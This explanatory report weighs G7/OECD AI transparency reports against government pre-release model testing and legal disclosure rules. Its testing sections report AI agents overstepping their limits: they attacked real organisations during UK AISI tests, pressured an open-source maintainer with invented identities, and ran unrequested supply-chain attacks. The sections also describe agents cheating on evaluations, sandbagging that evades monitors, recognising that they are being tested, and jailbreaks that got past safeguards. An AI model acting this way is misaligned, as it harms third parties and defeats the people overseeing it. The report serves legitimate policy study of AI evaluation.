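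In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 participating organisations. Seven were Japanese companies and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The other eight organisations, including Anthropic, did not give interviews. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report themselves. They took part as individuals, with a promise of anonymity, and the researchers allowed 30 to 45 minutes per company. On 3 June the researchers presented their results at a closed meeting in Tokyo, which most interviewees attended, along with government officials, academics and members of Japan's AI Safety Institute.

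The Tokyo interviews are the best evidence on why companies took part and what the work was like, but weak evidence on small firms, because every interviewee came from a company that Bogen and colleagues classify as large.

### What the companies reported doing

Most of what is known about the contents of the first round as a whole comes from the OECD. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the September review, describes a wide variety of approaches. Many organisations use red-teaming and AI-assisted tools to test their systems. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds at which a model must have additional safeguards. Larger technology firms tend to concentrate on society-wide risks and have more advanced methods for evaluating them. According to *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD post on the first 19 reports, smaller organisations focus more on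 their own sectors.

Companies that served consumers often published system cards or similar documents, while those that sold to other businesses tended to share this information privately, through contracts. Organisations commonly engaged with governments and universities, but their engagement with civil society was less developed. Most told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some larger firms had adopted watermarks or other technical means of marking AI-generated content.

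These findings are a useful summary of what organisations claim to do. The OECD went further in the first sentence of its press release, stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", which OECD (2025) attributes to the review. Twenty sets of unverified answers can show only that companies describe such steps, some in more detail than others. Showing that systems have become more robust would require measuring the systems.

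### Few numbers, and plans mixed with practice

The most serious criticism is that organisations described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely included error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would let a reader judge how well the programmes work. According to Bogen and colleagues, most also failed to separate what they already do from what they are planning or trying out. A sentence such as "we assess risks throughout development" might describe an established routine or a plan for next year.

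The answers lacked detail partly because many of the OECD's questions had the form "does your organisation do X?", which companies could answer truthfully without explaining how they do X. On privacy, for instance, they tended to confirm that they had policies but said little about how they remove personal information from training data or stop a model from revealing it. They gave even less detail about who is responsible for managing risks.

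Differences in scope also made the reports harder to compare. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten covered both these and particular models, and one concentrated on a model. About a third answered some questions by referring to their earlier answers, as OpenAI did for 1f, so a reader comparing answers to one question across companies has to piece them together. Ema and colleagues found that vocabulary made comparison difficult too, because companies often used words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses.

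Companies with more resources did not always give more detail. Some developers of large general-purpose models relied on their published policies and were vague about how those policies work in practice, although these developers have the staff to write long answers and attract the closest scrutiny. Large companies that sell software to other businesses described their safety teams and testing systems in technical detail. Small developers were often specific about testing but had less to say about governance, and some used the report partly as advertising.

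Bogen and colleagues suggest that public scrutiny makes the big developers more careful about what they disclose. That's plausible, but the reports alone can't prove it, because a developer that already publishes long system cards might see no reason to repeat that information in its report.

Version 2.0, with its tick boxes, fixes some of this. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how large companies respond to AI risks, acknowledges the improvement but points out that organisations still don't have to disclose which risks they are exposed to, or which safety measure is meant to reduce which risk. They could describe a whole risk management system without naming any risk it protects against. The paper argues for reporting against a fixed list of controls and the risks they address. Its verdict on the first round comes from Bogen and colleagues, so it isn't an independent finding that the reports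 were hard to compare.

### The objections to scoring

Grading the reports could make them easier to compare. Ema and colleagues presented grading criteria and a sample ranking at the Tokyo meeting, but some participants objected strongly.

Opponents of scoring the reports argued that participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad grade could choose not to report at all. They said scoring could penalize companies for honesty, because one that admits to a gap might rank below one that hides it. They also argued that companies' business models differ so much that a single scale would treat a chatbot developer and a telecoms operator as if they did the same job.

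The researchers came to share much of this view. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a scorer gave points for mentioning independent red-teaming, every company would soon mention it. In slides for an OECD workshop the following week, Ema and colleagues recorded a preference for keeping the framework "voluntary and non-evaluative".

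One reason to be sceptical of these objections is that many of the people who raised them worked for companies that would receive the grades. Customers and campaigners might have reacted differently. The lack of any comparison can also discourage companies with excellent practices from taking part, because they get little credit if outsiders can't distinguish their reports from mediocre ones. Bogen and colleagues also note that companies may resist comparison because it would expose where they lag behind.

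The objections are convincing against a single overall score but much less convincing against checking particular statements. For example, someone could confirm whether UK AISI tested a certain model before release, and this wouldn't require ranking anyone. Ema and colleagues themselves call verification of accuracy "a fundamental prerequisite". They suggest that audits and quality assurance might work better outside the framework, in which case the reports would stay as they are and someone else would check them.

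The *Handbook* tells companies that readers care less about the details of a report than about the attitude it conveys. This advice may encourage nervous first-time participants to admit what they haven't done yet. But someone deciding whether to buy a company's software, or trust its model with sensitive work, needs the details. The *Handbook* also says that customers are expected to use the reports as a starting point for vetting suppliers, and that closer business relationships require fuller information.

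### What participants gained

Companies seem to have valued writing a report at least as much as the report itself. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed mentioned benefits inside their own organisations. Several participants told the OECD the same, and they hadn't expected these benefits.

Nobody in a large company knows the answers to all 39 questions, so whoever coordinates the report has to ask engineers how they test models, lawyers how they handle copyright, and security staff how they restrict access. The coordinator may discover that nobody has written a practice down, that two departments define an "incident" differently, or that everyone thought someone else was responsible for a decision. The interviews support at least part of this account, since some companies found they had to collect new information and prepare additional documents.

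NTT, another Japanese telecoms group, appears to have found the exercise worthwhile. Muneki Nemoto of NTT writes in the *Handbook* that taking an active part in the Hiroshima process strengthened cohesion across the group's international work. NTT also filed an updated report in September 2025, about five months after its first and well before the OECD's annual deadline.

The work could also be a burden. The OECD's estimate of three to four hours can't have included much internal negotiation. Japanese companies in particular struggled to get approval and to persuade colleagues that the report mattered, and the April deadline meant doing this around the end of their financial year in March. Several interviewees complained that few people inside or outside their companies had heard of the framework. Similarly, about half of the respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of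 it but didn't know it in detail.

How much a company benefits internally probably depends on how it writes its report. It may learn a lot if it has to work out its answers for the first time, but very little if it mostly links to existing pages or has software summarise public material. However, KDDI's representative also credits the process with helping the company review its progress.

Participants also hoped for external benefits, including more trust from customers, easier recruitment, and influence on future regulation. One thought that interest from shareholders and institutional investors could become a strong incentive. There is less evidence for these benefits. Neither Ema and colleagues nor Bogen and colleagues give an example of a customer who chose a supplier, or an investor who bought shares, because of a report.

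Even the evidence for internal benefits comes almost entirely from the people who did the work. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether completing the framework helped bring about changes in their policies, with yes, maybe and no as the possible answers. The published study doesn't include the tally or identify any policy that a company changed.

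## What governments learn by testing a model

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 report that it worked with the American and British institutes, but it did not include what they had found. UK AISI and OpenAI have since published some of the findings, OpenAI in a September 2025 post titled *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. These findings are a different kind of evidence from questionnaire answers, because people outside the company tried to make its products fail and recorded how often they succeeded.

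### How a test works

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both institutes, which have also tested Anthropic's models. UK AISI announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

The two sides also have to agree on how much access the testers get. With the least access, testers use the model as a customer would, through an app or an API. They can see how the finished product behaves, but when it refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or a safeguard stopped it. To find out, they need a version with some of the safeguards removed, which developers call "helpful-only".

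UK AISI had such versions of OpenAI's models when it tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. OpenAI also gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and access to the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations (the text a model writes while working through a problem). The company turned off certain protections so that testers could probe individual parts of the system, and it stopped banning their accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages. Testers who have them find more weaknesses in less time, but some of those weaknesses would be very hard for anyone else to find.

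The time allowed for testing varies a lot. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through two product launches, with meetings about once a week. A test tied to a single launch has to fit into the time the developer leaves before release. This can be tight, because one attempt at a hard task may last for days. In UK AISI's newest published test, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, needed a median of 42.6 hours to break into a simulated company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

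Testers choose their methods according to what they want to know. To measure a dangerous ability, they set tasks with answers that can be checked. Many of the cybersecurity tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Harder ones take place on a cyber range, a simulated network of many computers. Testers repeat each task because models don't behave identically every time. They also limit how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) the model can use in one attempt. To test safeguards, they attack them by hand and with automated tools. To learn what a model does without being told to, they give it a goal and look for actions that nobody asked for.

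Afterwards they read the transcripts, partly to catch cheating. UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it does something prohibited or out of scope to achieve its goal. In July 2026 the institute announced that every model it had tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). UK AISI reviews transcripts manually before it publishes results on capabilities, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating in those results has gone undetected.

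Testers first send their findings privately to the developer, then test again after it makes changes. The public learns less, and usually later. For example, UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. It is reasonable to keep some details private, because a full description of a working attack would help anyone who wanted to repeat it.

### Voluntary access in Britain and America

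*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that Parliament would have to legislate to give it one. The institute depends on goodwill, which became uncertain during the dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1 in September and October 2026.

The American arrangements are also voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that CAISI has agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The European Commission has more power because the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine providers that refuse access.

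On 2 June 2026, President Trump added a second American route with Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for what he called "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models belong in this category, based on a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. Under the framework, developers could:

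- ask the government whether a model they are developing is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The order provides for government access for up to 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. A developer that gave the government access for only two days would still be within the order's terms. People often describe this inaccurately as access 30 days before general release. One example is *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

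An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days before public launch, according to The Washington Times (2026). Companies reportedly worried that such a long period could delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries' testers. In the final version, Trump also ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

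The order doesn't mention CAISI. Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the framework. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which only has to be consulted, through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that some officials had wanted traditional security agencies to lead on national security and AI.

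The American process is harder for outsiders to follow because the benchmarks are classified and the order contains no plan to publish agencies' assessments. Agencies may share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Days after Trump signed the order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop making its evaluations public. In late 2024, the two institutes had jointly published pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

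Some of CAISI's work has still become public since then. In July 2026, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. The reported instruction may have had exceptions, perhaps for foreign models or joint work, but this one publication isn't enough to tell which.

The US government also has powers over AI models that don't depend on a testing agreement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it announced that the government had barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the model under an export control directive. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to suspend the model for all customers. According to the Center for AI Safety, the government reportedly acted after warnings that researchers at Amazon had found a way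 around Fable's safeguards. If so, the evidence behind the strongest US action against a model up to that point came from a private company rather than a government test.

### Flaws in OpenAI's products, 2025

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, including on websites where the user has logged in. CAISI used early access to the product to learn how it was built. It then attacked the version OpenAI released in July 2025, so this attack, the most widely cited part of the work, was not strictly pre-deployment testing.

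CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using in a session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's team at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It later found that combining the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself got past those protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

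OpenAI credits the discovery to the range of skills on CAISI's team. A specialist in AI models might never have found the flaws, and a specialist in ordinary software security might have concluded that they were harmless and stopped there. Any company could hire people with similar skills, but OpenAI's own testing had missed these flaws in a product already on the market.

UK AISI's work on biological misuse took longer and covered more. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods of getting a system to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led it to change the product, change how it enforced its policies, and further train its classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content). Several of the weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured its products, and they let malicious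 material through without triggering the moderation system. Testing one model's answers would not have revealed these weaknesses, because they depended on how the parts worked together.

By the end, evading all the safeguards required sophisticated techniques. Developing such an attack set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards "substantially strengthened".

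This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. The company doesn't say how severe each weakness was, how many it left unfixed, or how often attacks succeeded before and after the changes. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* covers UK AISI's broader trends report of December 2025. Every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

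### A simulated network attack, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it generally, because it judged the model too good at finding weaknesses in software. That month UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which let outsiders check Anthropic's claim against another organization's measurements.

The most demanding test used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag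 tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

UK AISI notes that the range had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. The model also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the failure doesn't prove that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

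Ten attempts are also a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result shows that the model could complete the attack, but it's a poor estimate of how often the model would succeed.

Within eight months this test had become too easy for the best models.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never finished, average of 16 steps out of 32 |
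| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished in every completed run |
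| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished in every completed run |

ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the May figures from UK AISI. Zero Energy, the range from December, has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and UK AISI didn't plant a route through it for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429.

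The December results have limits, because UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was on duty to respond to the attack. Help Net Security reports that a configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he still urged organisations to improve their defences and to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Test results can therefore be useful to people who have never used the model, since they may have to defend themselves against someone who uses it.

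### Tests that reached the live internet, July 2026

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. They found that agents meant to attack a simulated network had instead started to act against real people and organisations. UK AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

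UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

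UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI explains that the instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go out of scope to solve the task. Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed, so the mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior.

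This was a failure by the testers as well as a finding about the models. UK AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as the models improved. It noticed the problem afterward through general security monitoring, not by watching the tests as they ran. It has since required staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and promised real-time monitoring and better checks that tasks are solvable. It also planned an independent review by METR. Testing dangerous abilities exposes a government to risks that the OECD doesn't face when it publishes questionnaires.

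### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, September 2026

UK AISI then looked for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, again with the cyber classifiers turned off, and looked for unrequested supply-chain attacks on targets outside the scope of the task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs. Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Vague instructions might have explained the behaviour in July, so UK AISI rewrote them to make clear that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

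Unlike the two earlier models, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is better than attacking without asking, but an agent that treats such a reply as permission needs something other than its own judgement to stop it.

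OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. The company described Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at staying within its authorised scope. Part of its evidence was a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Socket, a software security company, reports in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or roughly one per 1,600 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or roughly one per 740.

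Both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI sampled the work that its staff give the model, and most of that work gives it little reason to attack anyone. UK AISI gave the model a hacking task and looked for a type of failure it already knew about. A model could become safer in everyday programming and more dangerous when it has a hard goal and few restrictions. OpenAI's figure is probably more relevant to a company that wants help with its code, while UK AISI's matters more to someone deciding how closely to watch an agent that can already break into networks.

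UK AISI obtained the 29.2% figure after turning off the relevant standard safeguards, which OpenAI designed to block such attacks, so the figure does not estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. The institute considers it only "possible" that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

### The limits of testing

Each test covers one version of a model. After UK AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic gave the institute a newer version, which performed better and finished a range that the first had failed. By May, the April results understated what the model could do. Testing a model alone also can't show how it behaves in every product that a developer later builds around it. On 29 September 2026, the day after UK AISI published its findings on Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents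 that use the same model.

Limited time and computing power also make models look less capable than they are. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its April tests, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. The institute expects it would have done better with a higher limit. A failure can therefore mean either that the model couldn't do the task or that the testers stopped too early, and an attacker with more money might get further.

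Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. In an experiment published in April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's first attempts to prevent this, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can find out this much may also work out that the company it is attacking in a test isn't real.

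UK AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its findings on Astra. It's hard to know which way this distorts the results. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it assumes nobody can get hurt. The July incident is some evidence that these attacks can occur outside simulations, although the institute could not establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

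A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it, at least when told to evade them. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this on its own. If a future model did, an institute could wrongly conclude that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

Outsiders also see only part of what the institutes learn. They may know that UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports without knowing what was in them, or that a model performed well on a published test without knowing about other tests the institute kept private. UK AISI might also avoid embarrassing the companies whose goodwill it needs. Its Astra findings are evidence against this, since it published an unflattering result about OpenAI's flagship model within weeks of the launch, but it could still have withheld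 other unflattering results.

Testing a model shows little about how a company is run, which is the subject of much of the Code. Some of the institutes' work gets closer to company practice. In July 2026 UK AISI described its efforts to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models, and the work on ChatGPT Agent showed that OpenAI could fix a serious flaw within a day. But the results don't show who at a company reads them before a launch, or whether that person has the authority to stop the launch.

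## Do the reports duplicate tests or other disclosures?

People who call the OECD reports redundant may mean that a report repeats what a government learns by testing a model, or that it repeats what the company already publishes elsewhere, by choice or under a law. The two claims need separate evidence, because a report could contain nothing that a test would find and still repeat the company's website.

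Losing a vague or unverified answer may not matter much, but the answer is a duplicate only if the same information exists elsewhere.

### Five matters that a report and a test might share

Overlap is most likely on dangerous abilities, because the G7 put weapons and cyberattacks at the top of its list of risks and the institutes concentrate on them. In its report, a company explains which dangers it looks for and sometimes the level of ability at which it would add safeguards. OpenAI gave two such thresholds in 2025. An institute measures how capable a particular model is. For example, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. Neither OpenAI's thresholds nor this test result could be inferred from the other.

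The 2026 reports seem to be similar. OECD staff have begun to publish findings from 31 of them, ahead of a full review that will now include reports filed up to 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those describe specific practices for identifying the risks. Eight assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model itself. This matters because an agent connected to a payment system can do more damage than the same model in a chat window. But these figures only count organisations that describe a practice, and a company with an excellent procedure for assessing agents could still have one that behaves dangerously. UK AISI measured behaviour directly, and reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested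 attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs.

The same is largely true of the strength of safeguards. Companies list their filters, monitoring and refusal training, while testers try to get past them and record how long it takes. The reports and tests could overlap if a company copied an institute's published result into its report. The institute's private results would be more valuable, but they can't go into a public report, so a company is most free to report the findings that readers can already get from the institute.

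Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In version 1, the OECD asked how organisations protect unreleased models and guard against insiders. The institutes' published tests contain very little about this, because testers mostly attack a model or a product rather than the servers where a company stores the weights. If the OECD stopped publishing reports, no test would replace the company's account of its security.

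Testing a model also doesn't reveal staff responsibilities. Organisations explain in version 2.0 who can approve a release, but UK AISI would learn this only if the company told it.

An institute sometimes sees up close how a company responds to one incident, as CAISI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. A report describes the general procedure, which the company may not follow in a crisis. Both tests and reports can miss a lot about how a company responds, as a breach in Australia shows. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI identified the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The company has since promised to alert affected organisations as soon as it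 is confident that an incident has occurred, but it hasn't committed to a deadline.

Incident disclosures can alert people to a particular breach, which an annual description of procedures can't do, and can record what an agent does elsewhere months after a test. OpenAI set up a separate channel for them in September 2026. It published six previously undisclosed incidents and promised to report unauthorised actions and escapes from oversight even when they harmed nobody, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. How often such incidents happen across the industry is still unknown, which is one of the gaps found by a review of 13 model providers (Smith, 2026, *report on foundation model impacts released*).

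So the reports don't duplicate the tests, which give outsiders independent measurements of what models can do. The reports contain companies' own accounts of security, responsibilities and incident procedures. Without them, outsiders would lose those accounts unless the companies had published them elsewhere, as the largest developers increasingly have to do.

### What developers already publish

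System cards cover individual models. Several developers also publish a company safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Three sets of legal rules now overlap with these documents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is separate from the G7's Code, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is already law, but its main duties start on 1 January 2027. The table is current as of December 2026.

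| Instrument | Who must report | On what | To whom | Public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Nobody; eligible organisations may | How the organisation manages AI risks | OECD | Yes, in full | Removal from the page of names and logos |
| System cards | Nobody, unless a law demands the content | One model or group of models | Anyone | Yes | None of their own |
| Company safety frameworks | Nobody, unless a law demands the content | Severe risks, thresholds and safeguards | Anyone | Usually | None of their own |
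| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it; the AI Act also binds those that don't | Model documentation and copyright; severe risks for the most advanced models | EU AI Office; on request, companies that build on the model | Mostly not | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework, new models, serious incidents | Anyone; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents | Yes, except incident reports and redacted material | Up to $1 million per violation |
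| New York's RAISE Act (main duties from January 2027) | Large developers of the largest models | Much the same as SB 53 | Anyone; a new state office for incidents | Much the same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The Code in the EU row is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. They can also show this in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing these rules. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* adds that following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, but its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a threat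 to public safety or to society at large. When the AI Office or a company building on the model asks for documentation, the developer generally has 14 days to provide the relevant parts. Other parts of the AI Act have yet to take effect, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year when the Act will fully apply.

SB 53 does the most to make the OECD reports redundant for big developers. It requires them to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights, how they govern themselves internally, and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Those are the three subjects on which an OECD report had the most to add to a test. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The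 statement about outside evaluators is at least as informative as a yes or no to the OECD's question about government institutes.

The EU also asks for more detail about responsibilities than the OECD does. Developers that follow the safety chapter have to assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They then describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). In an OECD report, a company could name one committee and give no further detail.

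When a legal disclosure and an OECD report cover the same point, the legal disclosure is usually the better source. A company that gives the OECD a false answer risks having its logo removed from a web page. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for making them.

### What only the OECD reports cover

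The reports only partly duplicate disclosures under SB 53, even for a company like OpenAI. SB 53 covers catastrophes, which it defines as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The OECD asks about everyday harms outside that definition, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that leaks personal information. It also asks about watermarks, research spending and work on problems like climate and health.

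The OECD reporting framework makes companies' answers public, whereas much of what developers prepare under the EU Code goes only to the AI Office or to business customers. A researcher who wants to know how a company classifies risks may therefore find the OECD report easier to get than the EU documents, even if the company wrote both from the same notes.

System cards also omit information about how models are built. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores what OpenAI disclosed about building its models. On the first 29 indicators, which cover training data and computing power, the company got one point, for explaining how website owners can keep its crawler out. Its system card describes the data as a mix of public information, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. In version 2.0 of its questionnaire,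 the OECD asks model developers about the sources of their training data, so a frank answer would provide new information. But a company that has kept this information out of its system card is unlikely to reveal it when answering is voluntary.

Some developers publish almost nothing about safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and for only nine at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests privately. An OECD report from any of these companies could add a great deal, but none has filed one. Taking part is easiest for companies that already publish a lot, so the makers of large models that do take part are mostly those whose reports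 are least needed.

### The case for a common format

The OECD sees repeated reporting as a problem its framework can help solve. A large developer might describe its red-teaming in a system card, its safety framework, documents for the AI Office, a California filing and answers to customers. Each version has different readers and a different level of detail, and somebody has to check that they don't contradict one another. Getting engineers and lawyers to agree on the answers again takes more work than typing them.

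The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, published at the first launch, argues that a questionnaire aligned with several risk management systems promotes consistency and "reduces redundancy in reporting requirements". Bogen and colleagues also describe preventing duplicated effort as one of the framework's design aims, but list duplication and cost among the concerns it still has to address.

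Companies make the argument more forcefully. Paula Goldman, the chief ethical and humane use officer at Salesforce, writes in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that regulatory fragmentation is a primary hurdle to responsible adoption of AI. Countries define risk and transparency differently, and she wants a common framework and language. Salesforce sells software around the world and helped to shape version 2.0, so it has an interest in fewer and more similar rules, but she could still be right about the cost of fragmentation.

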